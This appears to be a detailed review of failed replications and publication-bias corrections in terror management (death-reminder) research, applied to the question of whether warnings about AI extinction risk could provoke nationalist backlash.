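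The first two studies repeated the bail decision from the Tucson experiment. In one, with 203 people, those who had written about death set an average bail of $383, versus $328 in the comparison groups. In the other, with 103 people, those who had written about death set a lower average bail, $244 versus $321. Neither difference was significant, and neither was close to the ninefold gap found among the Tucson judges.

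In all five studies, people also rated the writer of an anti-American essay on a seven-point scale. In the first, the two groups gave almost identical ratings, and in the second, people who had written about death rated the critic slightly lower. In the third, which had 230 people, they rated the critic significantly higher, at 4.14 compared with 3.60. Their ratings were also higher in the fourth study, but not significantly. In the fifth, they rated the critic a little lower than the comparison groups did, as the theory predicts, but they also rated a pro-American writer a little lower. When Treger and colleagues pooled the ratings from all five studies, the effect was close to zero. Including these results would lower the average of 0.08 further.

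In the first study, 47 participants wrote about the sudden end of all human life, 41 wrote about dental pain, and others wrote about losing all their friends and family. Treger and colleagues found no significant differences between the three groups in bail or ratings of the critic. But with so few participants, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more between the extinction and dental pain groups, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

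These studies are weaker evidence than Many Labs 4 or the German experiments. Treger and colleagues did not preregister them, and they acknowledge that none of the samples was large enough to detect a modest effect reliably. They also published the five together because all had failed. This reverses the usual publication bias, so a reader who saw only such collections would underestimate the effect. Still, Treger and colleagues say that other researchers probably have many similar results they never published.

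Treger and colleagues also tested whether the death reminder affected only some groups of people. Endorsement of American values did not by itself change how people responded to the reminder in any of the first four studies. Self-esteem and religiosity did in some studies but not in others. The researchers ran so many of these tests that a few significant results were likely by chance alone.

### Could something else explain the failures?

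Defenders of the theory have offered several reasons why a real effect might not appear when the experiments are repeated. Each reason implies that the effect should have appeared under certain conditions.

Many of the failed experiments took place online, which may reduce the effect but cannot explain all of the failures. People who do surveys for a few cents want to finish quickly, and a researcher can't make sure that they spend several minutes on the filler task. But the Ithaca students took part in a laboratory, as did the participants in the first two German experiments and 117 of the 183 people in Treger and colleagues' fifth study. Sætrevik and Sjåstad's test of patriotism, which also failed, included 101 Norwegians in a laboratory as well as a larger online sample. Treger and colleagues also cite several published studies that did find effects online.

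Replications may also fail because participants don't engage with the task. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister and two colleagues reviewed 36 projects in which several laboratories tried to repeat a finding from social psychology. They counted only four clear successes and 27 failures, and they suspect that low engagement was a widespread problem. Participants often sat alone at a computer, followed a procedure streamlined for large numbers of people, and had little reason to care. The few experiments in which participants interacted face to face succeeded much more often.

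If participants were poorly engaged, the writing task should fail to make them think about death. However, *Registered Replication Report* (2025), on an experiment in 22 laboratories, found that the task does bring death-related words to mind. Laboratories with expert advice should also do better than those without, since much of the expertise lies in getting people into the right state of mind, but in Many Labs 4 they did no better. All the laboratories may still have run equally dull experiments, which would produce the sort of small effect that the two largest projects found hints of. But this defense does not much help someone who expects a backlash against extinction warnings, because a student who writes about her own death for several minutes gives the subject more attention than most people give a headline. A reader who believes the headline may, however, find it more disturbing than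 a classroom exercise.

Changes in politics and in students' values may also have affected the results. The laboratories in Many Labs 4 collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, before and after the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original authors said they would not run the study at such a time. The patriotic essays may have meant something different to students during that period. The essays are largely about patriotism and the rewards of hard work, and Treger and colleagues add that young Americans have become less patriotic and more doubtful that hard work leads to success. A participant with liberal values might defend those values after thinking about death, but an experiment that measures only patriotism would not detect this.

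This is the most plausible explanation, and researchers can test it. If the essays were the problem, the effect should appear among people who identify strongly with America, and in experiments whose essays fit the participants. Among the 272 people in Many Labs 4 who met all the original authors' conditions, the estimate was 0.05, though with a wide interval. The German experiments used suitable essays, and their combined effect was only 0.09.

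Treger and colleagues also suggest that writing about death has become less frightening because people discuss death more openly and see more of it in the media. They have no direct evidence for this. If they are right, the classic experiments may have been correct at the time, but today's readers of AI warnings should be as hard to disturb as the participants in recent experiments, because they grew up with the same media.

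It is easy to invent explanations for a failed replication after seeing the results. *Are we truly special and unique?* (2019) reports a failure to replicate another mortality salience experiment with Spanish participants. Reviewers suggested that Spaniards might care less than Americans about being unique, mind less about resembling animals, or fear death less. The researchers thought all of these explanations were unlikely but could not rule any of them out.

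The evidence that is hardest for skeptics to dismiss comes from Baumeister, who has little motive to favor terror management theory. He doesn't accept the theory and has disputed it with its founders for more than three decades, yet he says his own laboratory has replicated mortality salience effects more than a dozen times and that he has published these results in several papers. He accepts that the replication in many laboratories was honest and competent, but still believes the effect is real.

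Luck alone can't explain his record if the true effect is around 0.08. Treger and colleagues cite a review in which the average experiment had 87 participants. An experiment of that size would find a significant effect in the predicted direction only about 6 percent of the time, so a laboratory would need about 200 experiments to get a dozen successes. Flexible analysis would reduce that number. Baumeister acknowledges that psychologists used to try several analyses and report the best one, and that this inflated published effects, but he doubts that it could produce the same false finding again and again. Trying five unrelated analyses raises the chance of a false positive from 5 percent to 23 percent, but a dozen successes would still take about 50 experiments.

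Baumeister's laboratory may well do something that others don't, perhaps by getting students more involved. But Many Labs 4 set out to test whether such know-how matters by asking the original authors for advice on running the experiment, and their advice did not help. Baumeister could do more to settle the matter by preregistering the experiment in his own laboratory and reporting every attempt.

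## What remains of the published evidence after correcting for publication bias?

The replications repeated only a few experiments, and supporters of the theory can point to hundreds of others that found the predicted effect. In 2010 the psychologists Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher combined 277 of them in a meta-analysis, *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory*. The average effect was *r* = 0.35. This *r* is a correlation, which converts to *d* as follows:

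*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.70 / 0.94 ≈ 0.75.

An effect of 0.75 is just below the usual threshold for a large effect, and about ten times the 0.07 that Klein and colleagues reported for Many Labs 4. The most likely reason for such a gap is publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results while null results go unpublished.

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, looked for signs of publication bias in *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?*, a 2022 post on his blog Replicability-Index. He used a computer to extract 4,014 test results from 259 articles. Of these, 72 percent were significant, but he estimated that studies with this much statistical power should produce significant results only 14 percent of the time. The automated extraction included minor tests. When he used another team's hand-picked list of each study's most important tests,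 95 percent were significant, compared with an expected 9 percent.

### How selection inflates an effect

Suppose a reminder of death shifts people's judgments by only 0.2 standard deviations, and many researchers test this with 28 people in each group, about the average in this literature. With groups this small, chance will lead some researchers to find an effect of 0.5 and others to find one slightly below zero.

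With 28 people per group, an estimated effect has to exceed about 0.54 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, a study's power, meaning its chance of producing such an estimate, is only 11 or 12 percent. If journals publish only significant estimates, each one is more than two and a half times the true effect, and their average is about 0.67.

Even if the true effect were zero, the statistically significant results in the predicted direction would have an average effect size of about 0.65. A reader who saw only those results could hardly tell a small effect from none, and either would produce an average close to the 0.75 that Burke and colleagues found. Their average therefore gives little indication of the true effect's size.

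Researchers can avoid the problem by using larger samples. They usually aim for 80 percent power, and the number of people they need in each group is approximately

*n* = 15.7 / *d*².

With 28 people per group, a study has 80 percent power only if the true effect is at least about 0.75 standard deviations. For the same power, it would need about 390 people per group if the effect were 0.2, and about 3,200 if it were the 0.07 of Many Labs 4. These sample sizes are 15.7 divided by the square of the effect size. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power.

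### Four methods of correction

Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the terror management literature for publication bias in *Managing the terror of publication bias*. They analyzed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the method, and the methods often led to conflicting conclusions. Schimmack examined their results in a critical post from April 2025, *R.I.P Terror Management*.

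One method, p-curve, uses only the significant results. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05. If there is no effect, significant *p*-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so a fifth of them fall below 0.01. If studies have 80 percent power, about 74 percent do. The proportion of very small *p*-values is therefore evidence about the studies' average power, even when all the nonsignificant results are missing.

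Using p-curve, Chen and colleagues estimated the average statistical power of the significant studies at 25 percent, with an interval from 21 to 29. An earlier version of their work, also called *Managing the terror of publication bias*, covered 860 studies and gave 26 percent. Both figures are too high for a literature without any real effects, but they also mean that an exact repetition of a typical significant study would fail to reach significance about three times in four.

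Z-curve, which Schimmack helped to develop, also works from significant results but allows for differences in power between studies. Researchers convert each result into a *z*-score, roughly the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. A score above 1.96 is significant. In a literature with 80 percent power, the scores would peak at about 2.8. *An Average Power Primer* (Soto and Schimmack, 2026) shows that the scores in terror management research peak at 1.96 and then fall steeply. Researchers use the shape of the distribution above 1.96 to estimate how many results are missing below it.

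The estimated average power was 19 percent for the studies that reached significance and 8 percent (interval 5 to 17 percent) for all studies conducted, including unpublished ones. If every study had 28 people per group and the same true effect, 8 percent power would correspond to an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations.

Selection models also use the nonsignificant results that were published. Researchers estimate how much less likely nonsignificant results were to be published than significant ones, then give the published ones extra weight to make up for those missing. Using such a model, Chen and colleagues estimated that about three quarters of the nonsignificant results were missing. The corrected average was *g* = 0.36, or *r* = 0.18, about half of what Burke and colleagues had found.

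Small studies need large estimates to reach significance, so selective publication makes them show larger effects than big studies. *Registered Replication Report* notes this pattern in terror management research, where some samples had as few as 17 people. Regression on sampling error uses the pattern to correct for publication bias. Researchers plot each study's estimate against its sampling error, fit a line through the points, and extend it to zero sampling error, which represents a study with an infinite sample. Chen and colleagues got a corrected estimate of −0.11, with an interval from −0.20 to −0.03. Taken literally, this means that death reminders on average have a slight effect opposite to the one the theory predicts.

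### Why the methods disagree

The power estimates are compatible. Studies that reach significance tend to have more power, so their average power can be 19 or 25 percent even if the average for all studies is 8 percent. But the average effect cannot be both 0.36 and −0.11, and both figures are fragile.

When Schimmack removed the 10% of studies with the largest effects, the regression estimate rose from −0.11 to 0.29. It rose rather than fell because the largest effects came from the smallest studies, which had made the regression line so steep that the estimate was below zero.

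The selection model has a different weakness. Chen and colleagues assumed that a nonsignificant result had the same chance of publication whether it went in the predicted direction or the opposite one. That is hard to believe, because only about 2 percent of the estimates in their data were negative. In *To Model or Not to Model Nonsignificant Results in Meta-Analyses?*, Schimmack allowed for stronger selection against negative results, and the estimated average effect fell from 0.35 to −0.34.

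The original selection model also implied that effects varied very widely between studies, with 95 percent of the true effects lying between −1.05 and 1.77. If they were normally distributed, as the model assumes, almost a third of the hypotheses in this literature would be wrong about the direction of the effect, and death reminders would often greatly weaken the attitudes they were supposed to strengthen. No theorist on either side believes that death reminders backfire this often or this strongly.

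Schimmack offers a simpler explanation in a later post, *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*. According to him, Chen and colleagues mistook *F*-values for *t*-values when they calculated effect sizes. Psychologists often report a comparison of two groups as an *F*-value, which is the square of the *t*-value. A study with 28 people per group and an *F* of 4.5 has a *t* of 2.12 and an effect size of 0.57. Entering 4.5 as the *t*-value gives an effect size of 1.20. The mistake hardly matters when *F* is near 1 but greatly exaggerates strong results, so it raises the average and makes the studies look more different than they are.

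The data for the published z-curve did not contain this mistake. When Schimmack calculated effect sizes from those data instead, the methods largely agreed.

| Method | Average effect with the original effect sizes | Average effect with Schimmack's recalculated effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Regression on sampling error | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Z-curve | 0.63 | 0.12 |

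The implausible variation almost disappeared as well. In the selection model, the standard deviation of the true effects fell from about 0.7 to 0.17.

This is probably the right explanation, since one correction removes several oddities. The recalculated figures are still rough, because Schimmack assumed that every experiment compared two groups of equal size and, as Soto and Schimmack mention, Chen and colleagues had recorded only significant results for the z-curve. The recalculated averages therefore depend heavily on assumptions about unseen results.

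Schimmack also has a stake in z-curve's reputation, and other methodologists dispute how well it works. In *concerns about the z curve method* (2026), an online discussion, one critic asks whether the software should warn users who have fewer than 500 or 1,000 studies. Schimmack replies that such criticism relies on extreme and implausible simulations. The terror management data cover about 825 studies, which is between those two limits. P-curve is disputed too, with Schimmack objecting that it assumes equal power in all studies. Data Colada, a blog by p-curve's inventors, presents simulations in which the method performs well even when effects vary.

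A fall from 0.75 to between 0.05 and 0.17 is steep even for psychology. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* found that correction lowered the median effect in psychological meta-analyses from 0.37 to 0.26. The closest parallel is ego depletion, the idea that using willpower temporarily exhausts it. The estimate for that effect dropped from 0.6 to less than 0.1, according to *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025), another of Schimmack's posts.

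### Could all of the effects be false?

Schimmack argued in April 2025 that the data cannot rule out the possibility that death reminders never had any effect. His argument depends on the z-curve interval for the percentage of all studies that produce significant results, which extends down to 5 percent. Chance alone would produce that percentage if death reminders had no effect, and journals could then have selectively published those studies.

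The same reasoning gives a maximum for the proportion of false positives at other levels of power. Suppose researchers run 1,000 studies and 170 are significant, which is the upper end of the interval. The proportion of false positives is highest if every study of a real effect succeeds. In that case about 874 studies must have tested effects that do not exist, and 5 percent of these, or 44, came out significant anyway. That is 26 percent of the 170. With 80 significant results out of 1,000, the maximum is about 60 percent, and with 50 it is 100 percent. (The journal version of Soto and Schimmack's article says at one point that an average power of 17 percent also allows about 100 percent, but this is a slip, and their preprint has the correct 26.)

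So the data are compatible with false positives making up anywhere from a minority of the results to all of them. Schimmack acknowledges that the data do not show that most results are false, and other evidence, including some of his own, counts against the possibility that all of them are.

If every effect were false, exact replications of the significant studies would succeed 5 percent of the time. The z-curve estimate for these studies is 19 percent, and Soto and Schimmack give an interval of 12 to 25 percent, which excludes 5. They accept that this result is less pessimistic. The p-curve estimate excludes 5 percent by an even wider margin.

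Without any real effect, researchers would also have had to run about 16,500 experiments and hide almost all of them to get 825 significant results. If they tried five analyses in each experiment and reported the best, about 3,600 experiments would be enough, which is conceivable over three decades. But picking the best of five analyses would leave only about 22 percent of the significant *p*-values below 0.01, compared with the roughly 39 percent implied by an average power of 25 percent.

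The most persuasive evidence for a small real effect is Schimmack's own comparison of small and large studies. The average *z*-score was 2.45 in samples of up to 50 people and 2.87 in samples of 400 to 1,000, and the relationship between sample size and *z*-score was significant (*p* = 0.001). If there were no effect, significant results would average about 2.34 regardless of sample size. If the true effect were 0.17 in every study, they would average about 2.4 in samples of 40 people and 2.8 in samples of 600, which is much closer to what Schimmack found. He took the comparison as evidence that even large studies have too little power. That may well be true, but a small real effect would produce roughly the same pattern.

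He got a similar result from a model in which all studies have the same power. For all but 15 studies with extreme scores, the estimate was 12 percent, almost exactly the power of the imaginary study with 28 people per group and a true effect of 0.2. Under this model, no result is a false positive, but every published estimate is far too large.

### Are some of the effects real?

Chen and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion. They argue that some of the studies must have tested real effects, although most had too little power and many individual findings may be spurious. The p-curve and sample-size evidence supports the claim that some of the effects are real. Chen and colleagues also point out that studies published since psychologists began reforming their methods in 2011 seem to provide better evidence. Schimmack checked studies published after 2015 and found a higher estimate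 of power but a wider interval, so the improvement could be due to chance. Once he accounted for sample size, the year of publication made no difference.

Readers can't tell from their conclusion which effects are real. Suppose that 44 percent of the significant results are false positives and that the rest come from studies with 30 percent power. The average power would then be 19 percent for the significant studies and about 9 percent for all studies, which matches the z-curve results. But the data would also fit reasonably well if all the effects were real and tiny. A campaigner who wants to cite one experiment on nationalism would therefore have no way of knowing whether it was sound.

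Soto and Schimmack suggest that terror management researchers examine the 15 studies with *z*-scores above 6 to find out what sets them apart. Such a score would occur by chance about twice in a billion tests. Schimmack warns, however, that computational errors or fabricated data can also produce extreme scores.

The two sides also disagree about how large an effect future researchers should expect. Chen and colleagues recommend planning for *r* = 0.18, about *d* = 0.37, with 200 people per group instead of the usual 28. If they are right, a study of that size would get a statistically significant result more than 95 percent of the time. If the true effect is *d* = 0.17, as in the recalculated selection model, it would do so only about 40 percent of the time, and if it is 0.07, about 11 percent. Schimmack therefore expects researchers who follow this advice to be disappointed.

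The estimate of 0.37 is probably too high. It comes from the selection model with the inflated effect sizes, and it is well above the results of Many Labs 4 and the German experiments, neither of which depends on a correction for missing studies. The best guess from the published literature is an average effect between 0.05 and 0.2, and the preregistered experiments suggest a value nearer the bottom of that range.

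This average covers many kinds of experiment, a few of which could have much larger effects. However, the theory's predictions about extinction warnings involve interactions, in which the same reminder of death should push nationalists one way and environmentalists another, and predictions of this type have done worse than most. In their earlier version, Chen and colleagues found that studies testing interactions had lower statistical power than studies testing a simple difference between groups. When Schindler and colleagues reviewed interactions between death reminders and social norms, correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.34 to between −0.36 and 0.15.

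Interactions also require large samples to detect. To detect a difference of 0.2 between nationalists' and environmentalists' reactions to a reminder of death, a researcher would need to test both kinds of people with and without the reminder, with about 785 people in each of the four groups. The total of 3,140 is four times the number needed to detect a simple effect of the same size.

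## Are the reported effects caused by thoughts of death?

Even if death reminders have a small effect on people's judgments, thoughts of death may not be the cause. According to terror management theory, writing about death makes death-related thoughts more accessible, and people then defend their worldview to keep those thoughts out of consciousness. An experiment that measures only how high people set bail or how they rate an essay tests neither step. Recent experiments with several thousand people suggest that writing about death does make such thoughts more accessible, but only slightly and not at the time the theory predicts. There is much less evidence that these thoughts cause worldview defense, and psychologists have proposed several other causes.

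### Does writing about death bring death to mind?

Sean Rife and colleagues ran the largest test for *Registered Replication Report*. They recruited 4,641 students through 22 laboratories in 11 countries and kept 3,415 after excluding those who knew the theory, ignored the instructions, left questions blank or finished in under five minutes. The students took part online and wrote about either their own death or dental pain. About half then went straight to a word task. To create a delay, the rest first read a short news article about a renovated hotel and answered four questions about it.

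Some students did the usual word puzzle, in which six of the 25 incomplete words could become death-related. The others had to make five words of their own from a set of letters.

Students who had written about death filled in an average of 0.17 more death-related words on the puzzles, out of a possible six, than students who had written about dental pain (95 percent interval 0.06 to 0.29). That is about one extra word for every six students. Scores within a laboratory typically had a standard deviation of about one word, so the effect size was also about 0.17. When students made their own words, the difference was 0.06. Both differences were statistically significant, but only two of the 22 laboratories found a significant difference on the puzzles in their own data.

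The laboratories collected the data over about a year from spring 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rife and colleagues think this may have exaggerated the effect, because death was already on people's minds. The pandemic could just as easily have reduced the effect, because the news would also have reminded students in the dental pain group of death, leaving less for the writing task to add. Students working at home without supervision may also have given the writing task little attention.

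### Do people suppress thoughts of death at first?

Terror management theory claims that people first suppress thoughts of death, which then rebound. This claim draws on the psychologist Daniel Wegner's experiments, in which people who had tried not to think of a white bear thought of it more once they stopped trying. Darrell's master's thesis, *Die at the Right Time* (2018), describes Wegner's explanation that suppressing a thought requires unconsciously checking for signs of it, which makes the thought more likely to return.

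*Ironic effects of thought suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) reports that earlier meta-analyses consistently found rebound for thoughts in general. But Wegner told his participants to suppress a thought, whereas terror management theory assumes that people who have just written about death suppress thoughts of it without being told to.

In 2012 the psychologists David Trafimow and Jamie Hughes published evidence against this assumption. In their third experiment, which had about 120 participants, people who did the word task immediately after writing about death produced an average of 0.94 death-related words, compared with 0.58 for the other groups, which included people who had written about death and then waited. The effect size was 0.37, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.73, so the result was barely significant.

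Rife and colleagues repeated this experiment and found the same pattern, with a smaller difference of 0.08 words. Their text reverses the difference at one point, but the laboratory averages make the direction clear. On the word puzzles, the delay lowered the number of death-related words by 0.20, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.31. FORRT's *Testing the Death Thought Suppression and Rebound Hypothesis*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as a success because it reproduced the original finding, which contradicts the theory.

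If equal numbers of students did and did not have a delay, the two puzzle results together imply that students in the death group who went straight to the puzzles filled in about 0.27 more death-related words than the dental pain group, and that those who read about the hotel first filled in only about 0.07 more. So most of the effect had worn off by the point when researchers usually measure worldview defense.

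Christopher Steinman and John Updegraff had reached the opposite conclusion in a 2015 meta-analysis. Darrell explains that they measured delay by whether there was one, how many filler tasks it contained, and roughly how many minutes it lasted. For delays of up to about eight minutes, longer ones went with larger increases in death-thought accessibility.

Rife and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point because they assigned the delay at random. Steinman and Updegraff compared studies from a literature with severe publication bias, and the studies with long delays may also have used different participants, reminders or filler tasks. In Rife and colleagues' experiment, the students with no delay produced the most death-related words. A defender of the theory could say that reading about a hotel takes too little time for thoughts of death to rebound, but then suppression should have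 kept the number of these words low in both groups.

Darrell timed the delay exactly to find which length worked best. He measured death-thought accessibility by how quickly people recognized death-related words on a screen. In an experiment with 180 students, those who had written about death were significantly faster than the comparison group only after ten minutes (512 milliseconds versus 585). In a later experiment with 345 people, the difference was significant only after five minutes (534 versus 564). Darrell concluded that ten minutes was best overall, but an effect that appears at ten minutes in one experiment and at five in the next could easily be chance.

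*Measuring American adults' perceptions about human existence* (LaPorte, Emanuel and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Sheldon Solomon, one of the theory's founders, also failed to find suppression and rebound. The study surveyed 1,000 people, using a questionnaire about death anxiety as the reminder. Participants completed two sets of word puzzles, separated by a mood questionnaire that took three to five minutes. Scores rose with one order of the puzzles and fell with the other, whether or not participants had received the reminder. The researchers suspect that the reminder was too weak or that the puzzles did not work well online. Leung et al. (2024), in *Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts*, also found no significant effect of the reminder or the delay in their first study, and they also suspect the puzzles.

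### How serious is the contradiction?

Two commentaries disagree about what Rife and colleagues' results imply. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* calls suppression and rebound a post hoc assumption that researchers adopted because their effects appeared only after a delay. It warns that ignoring the contradiction "trends toward degenerative science". The philosopher Imre Lakatos used a similar term for research programs that keep adding assumptions to explain away failures and no longer predict anything new.

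This criticism is partly fair, since the account grew out of Ochsmann's failed replication. However, the account also made a new prediction about word puzzles, which allowed Rife and colleagues to test it. The criticism would be fairer if theorists now kept the account unchanged, or if they dropped the delay from their experiments without first showing that worldview defense appears immediately.

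The other commentary, *Multilab Replications Provide Theoretical and Methodological Insight*, accepts that the results are inconsistent with suppression and rebound, but argues that the writing task may have been too mild to reveal the consequences of thinking about death. It compares the task to touching a warm plate, which feels hotter than a cool plate but doesn't hurt. An experimenter who used only these two plates might wrongly conclude that heat does not cause pain. Among students who wrote about death and then made their own words, only 23 percent produced any death-related words. If worldview defense requires more intense thoughts of death, the mild task could explain why Many Labs 4 did not find it.

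Some replications may have failed because their reminders of death were too mild. Few of them measured death-thought accessibility, so it is usually impossible to check whether participants were thinking about death. But hundreds of published experiments used the same two questions, and if those questions are too mild to produce worldview defense, those experiments should have failed as well. Stronger reminders may not help, since Ochsmann found the effects only with milder ones. The strength of the reminder still matters for extinction warnings, because a reader who believes that AI will kill her children may think about death far more intensely than a student completing a course requirement.

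### Do thoughts of death cause worldview defense?

Rife and colleagues suggest that the writing task may simply bring related words to mind, as writing about any subject might. Someone who has just written about cooking would probably find it easier to think of "oven" and "spoon", but that wouldn't show that she was managing a fear. They recommend comparing death with other subjects and measuring worldview defense without a delay.

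Even if thoughts of death do cause worldview defense, the writing task may not produce enough of them. Suppose that raising death-thought accessibility by one standard deviation increases worldview defense by 0.3 standard deviations, which is a fairly strong relationship. The writing task raised accessibility by about 0.17, so its effect on defense would be

0.17 × 0.3 ≈ 0.05.

A researcher would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect. The calculation probably understates the effect somewhat, because six puzzle words are a crude measure and random measurement error makes effects look smaller. Still, it suggests that the theory could be right about the mechanism even if the standard experiment is almost useless for demonstrating it.

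Darrell tested both steps together in his experiment with 345 people, who did the word recognition task and then judged the writers of a pro-American and an anti-American essay. Those who had written about death recognized death-related words faster but were no more biased toward the pro-American writer at any delay. Darrell concluded that accessible thoughts of death predicted more defense, but his figures show the opposite. People who took longer to recognize the words, and so presumably had death less in mind, were slightly more biased toward the pro-American writer.

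### Other explanations for the reported effects

Writing about death may also leave people feeling uncertain, insignificant or powerless. The psychologist Kees van den Bos argues that people defend their beliefs because they feel uncertain about themselves. In experiments published in 2005, he and his colleagues asked people the two standard questions about either death or being uncertain. Both topics affected how people reacted to attacks on their cultural norms and to support for them, and uncertainty had the larger effect.

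The founders of terror management theory have replied that death disturbs people because it is certain, and that people often enjoy uncertainty, as when they gamble. But as Darrell points out, people don't know when they will die, so death is uncertain too. A better reply comes from experiments, mentioned by Treger and colleagues, in which the comparison group writes about uncertainty. If thinking about death still has a larger effect, uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. Van den Bos's results, however, suggest that uncertainty has the larger effect.

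In 2006 Steven Heine, Travis Proulx and Kathleen Vohs proposed that people need the world to make sense, and that when something disturbs one of their beliefs they hold more firmly to others. Proulx and Heine later tested this by having a different woman in the same clothes take the experimenter's place while participants were filling in a questionnaire. Most participants didn't notice the switch. When asked to set bond for a prostitute, as the Tucson judges had been, they set it higher than participants whose experimenter had stayed the same, even though the switch had nothing to do with death.

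Terror management theorists can answer that the switch might bring death to mind indirectly. LaPorte and colleagues consider it established that threats to cherished beliefs, self-esteem or close relationships make death-related thoughts more accessible. Researchers can check whether the switch does so by giving participants the word puzzles after it. Without that check, the theory becomes very hard to refute, because almost any unsettling experience could count as a hidden reminder of death.

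Immo Fritsche and colleagues argue that death reminders work by making people feel powerless. People normally can't choose when or how they die, and those who feel they have lost control of their lives may seek it through a group. In experiments published in 2008, Fritsche's team described death to some participants as uncontrollable and to others as self-inflicted. Cichocka et al. (2017), in the *Journal of Personality*, report that participants defended their own group more when death was described as uncontrollable. They also cite studies in which low personal control increased ethnocentrism and hostility toward the group's critics. *Control Motivation and Collective Identity*, a page on Fritsche's project from the German research funder DFG, lists later replications in different cultures in which the possibility of a self-determined death removed the effect.

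These results are hard for terror management theory to explain, because someone imagining a self-inflicted death is still thinking about dying. A defender could reply that people picture such a death as an escape from suffering, which makes it less frightening. Researchers could easily test this by asking participants how frightening they found each description. The answers would not settle the matter, however, since a death may frighten people less partly because they control it.

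Carlos David Navarrete and Daniel Fessler doubt that natural selection would have given people a system for calming the fear of death, since fear keeps animals away from danger. They think people facing a problem they can't solve alone try to win allies, and that praising the group's values is a good way to do so. Navarrete, Fessler and colleagues reported in 2004 that imagining a theft or social isolation could also make people favor someone who praised their country over someone who criticized it.

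The founders reply that their theory concerns the knowledge that death is inevitable, not the fear of an approaching predator. Evolution could have preserved fear of predators because it is useful, while people used culture to control the constant dread of an unavoidable death, which is not. McCabe and Erdem's experiment on takeaway food supports the founders a little, because writing about death had slightly more effect than writing about social exclusion.

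The theorists' best general argument is that thoughts of death return after a delay while other threats fade, so death must be special in some way. A 2011 meta-analysis by Andy Martens, Brian Burke and colleagues found that the effects of death reminders became stronger with longer delays, relative to the effects of threats to meaning and certainty. Burke's earlier meta-analysis had also found larger effects after delays of 7 to 20 minutes than after 2 to 6. But Rife and colleagues found that thoughts of death fade too, and Darrell's evidence on timing is inconsistent. In his second experiment, with 148 people, writing about death led to harsher judgments of flag burning and a destructive immigrant after 15 minutes but more lenient ones after five.

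The evidence for the rival explanations is also weak. Most of the supporting experiments date from before psychologists began to reform their methods, and if death reminders have an average effect of only 0.08, there is little to explain. The disagreement has become public. In July 2025, a week after declaring the social psychology of death dead, Inzlicht introduced a rebuttal by Heine in *The Reports of Terror Management Theory’s Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Inzlicht, 2025).

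### What each explanation implies for AI warnings

A warning that AI could kill everyone usually contains more than a threat of death. It may also describe machines that think better than people, a technology that nobody can control, and experts who disagree about the odds. Each explanation of the reported effects attributes the reaction to a different part of the message, and implies that another message containing that part would provoke the same reaction.

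| Proposed cause | Part of the warning that makes readers defensive | A message that should have a similar effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of death | Everyone could die | AI will make a deadly pandemic more likely |
| Uncertainty | Experts put the risk anywhere from almost zero to near certainty | Nobody knows whether your profession will exist in five years |
| Loss of meaning | Machines will surpass people at what seemed uniquely human | AI now writes better poems than people do |
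| Loss of control | Nobody will be able to stop the machines | AI will make the decisions about your loans, job and medical care |
| Need for allies | People face a powerful opponent that they can't resist alone | Criminals will use AI to empty your bank account |

A campaigner who fears a backlash might leave out extinction and warn only that humans are losing control of AI. If Fritsche is right, this would keep the part of the message that causes the backlash. The DFG page lists a study by Fritsche and two colleagues in which people who felt a loss of personal control were more attracted to groups capable of acting. For some readers, that group will be a nation trying to build the most powerful AI first, but for others it could be a campaign or an alliance of governments with a credible plan to slow development. A warning that presents such a plan might therefore increase support for precaution.

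If people mainly want allies, a reader of the warning will look to those whose help she would need, and the opinions of her friends and her party will matter more than the warning's wording. If people mainly want to reduce uncertainty, a warning should work better when it explains clearly what will happen next and what governments can do about it. If the warning threatens her sense of meaning, it may not affect her opinions about AI. Switching experimenters made Proulx and Heine's participants punish a prostitute more harshly, and a reader who has just learned that machines can outthink her might similarly become stricter about crime.

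A study of AI headlines could compare an extinction warning with a message about mass unemployment to see whether the threat of death adds anything to readers' reactions. But if both messages made readers equally defensive, the comparison could not identify the cause, because losing one's job can also threaten control, certainty and meaning. Researchers would have to vary these threats separately, for instance by telling half the readers of each message that an international agreement could still stop the danger.

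## Do death reminders increase nationalism?

Most people who warn that AI could kill everyone want governments to jointly slow its development. Communicators who advise against such warnings fear that frightened Americans will instead want the United States to build the most powerful AI before China does, and will dismiss a joint slowdown as naive. If Chinese readers react the same way, the warnings could speed up AI development.

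Terror management theory supports this fear only if death reminders strengthen people's attachment to their country and that attachment makes them want their country to win at AI. Psychologists have often tested the first claim but hardly ever the second.

### From nationalistic thoughts to support for war

In 2002 Jamie Arndt, Jeff Greenberg and Alison Cook reported that death reminders bring nationalistic thoughts to mind more readily, but only in men. They found this effect both after the usual writing task and a delay, and after flashing death-related words too briefly for participants to notice. The theory can explain the difference if American women rely less on their country for a sense of security, but it would then predict that an AI warning produces little nationalism in half the audience. People can also have a nationalistic thought in mind without supporting a nationalistic policy.

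*Who Uses Groups to Transcend the Limits of the Individual Self?* (Routledge, Juhl and colleagues, 2012) measured nationalism directly. The researchers asked 75 Chinese and 82 American students to write about death or extreme pain, then to rate statements about how important their nation was to them and how glad they were to belong to it. Writing about death raised nationalism among the Chinese students by about 0.65 standard deviations but had no significant effect on the Americans (*p* = 0.97). The researchers had predicted a stronger effect in China, where people tend to define themselves more by their groups.

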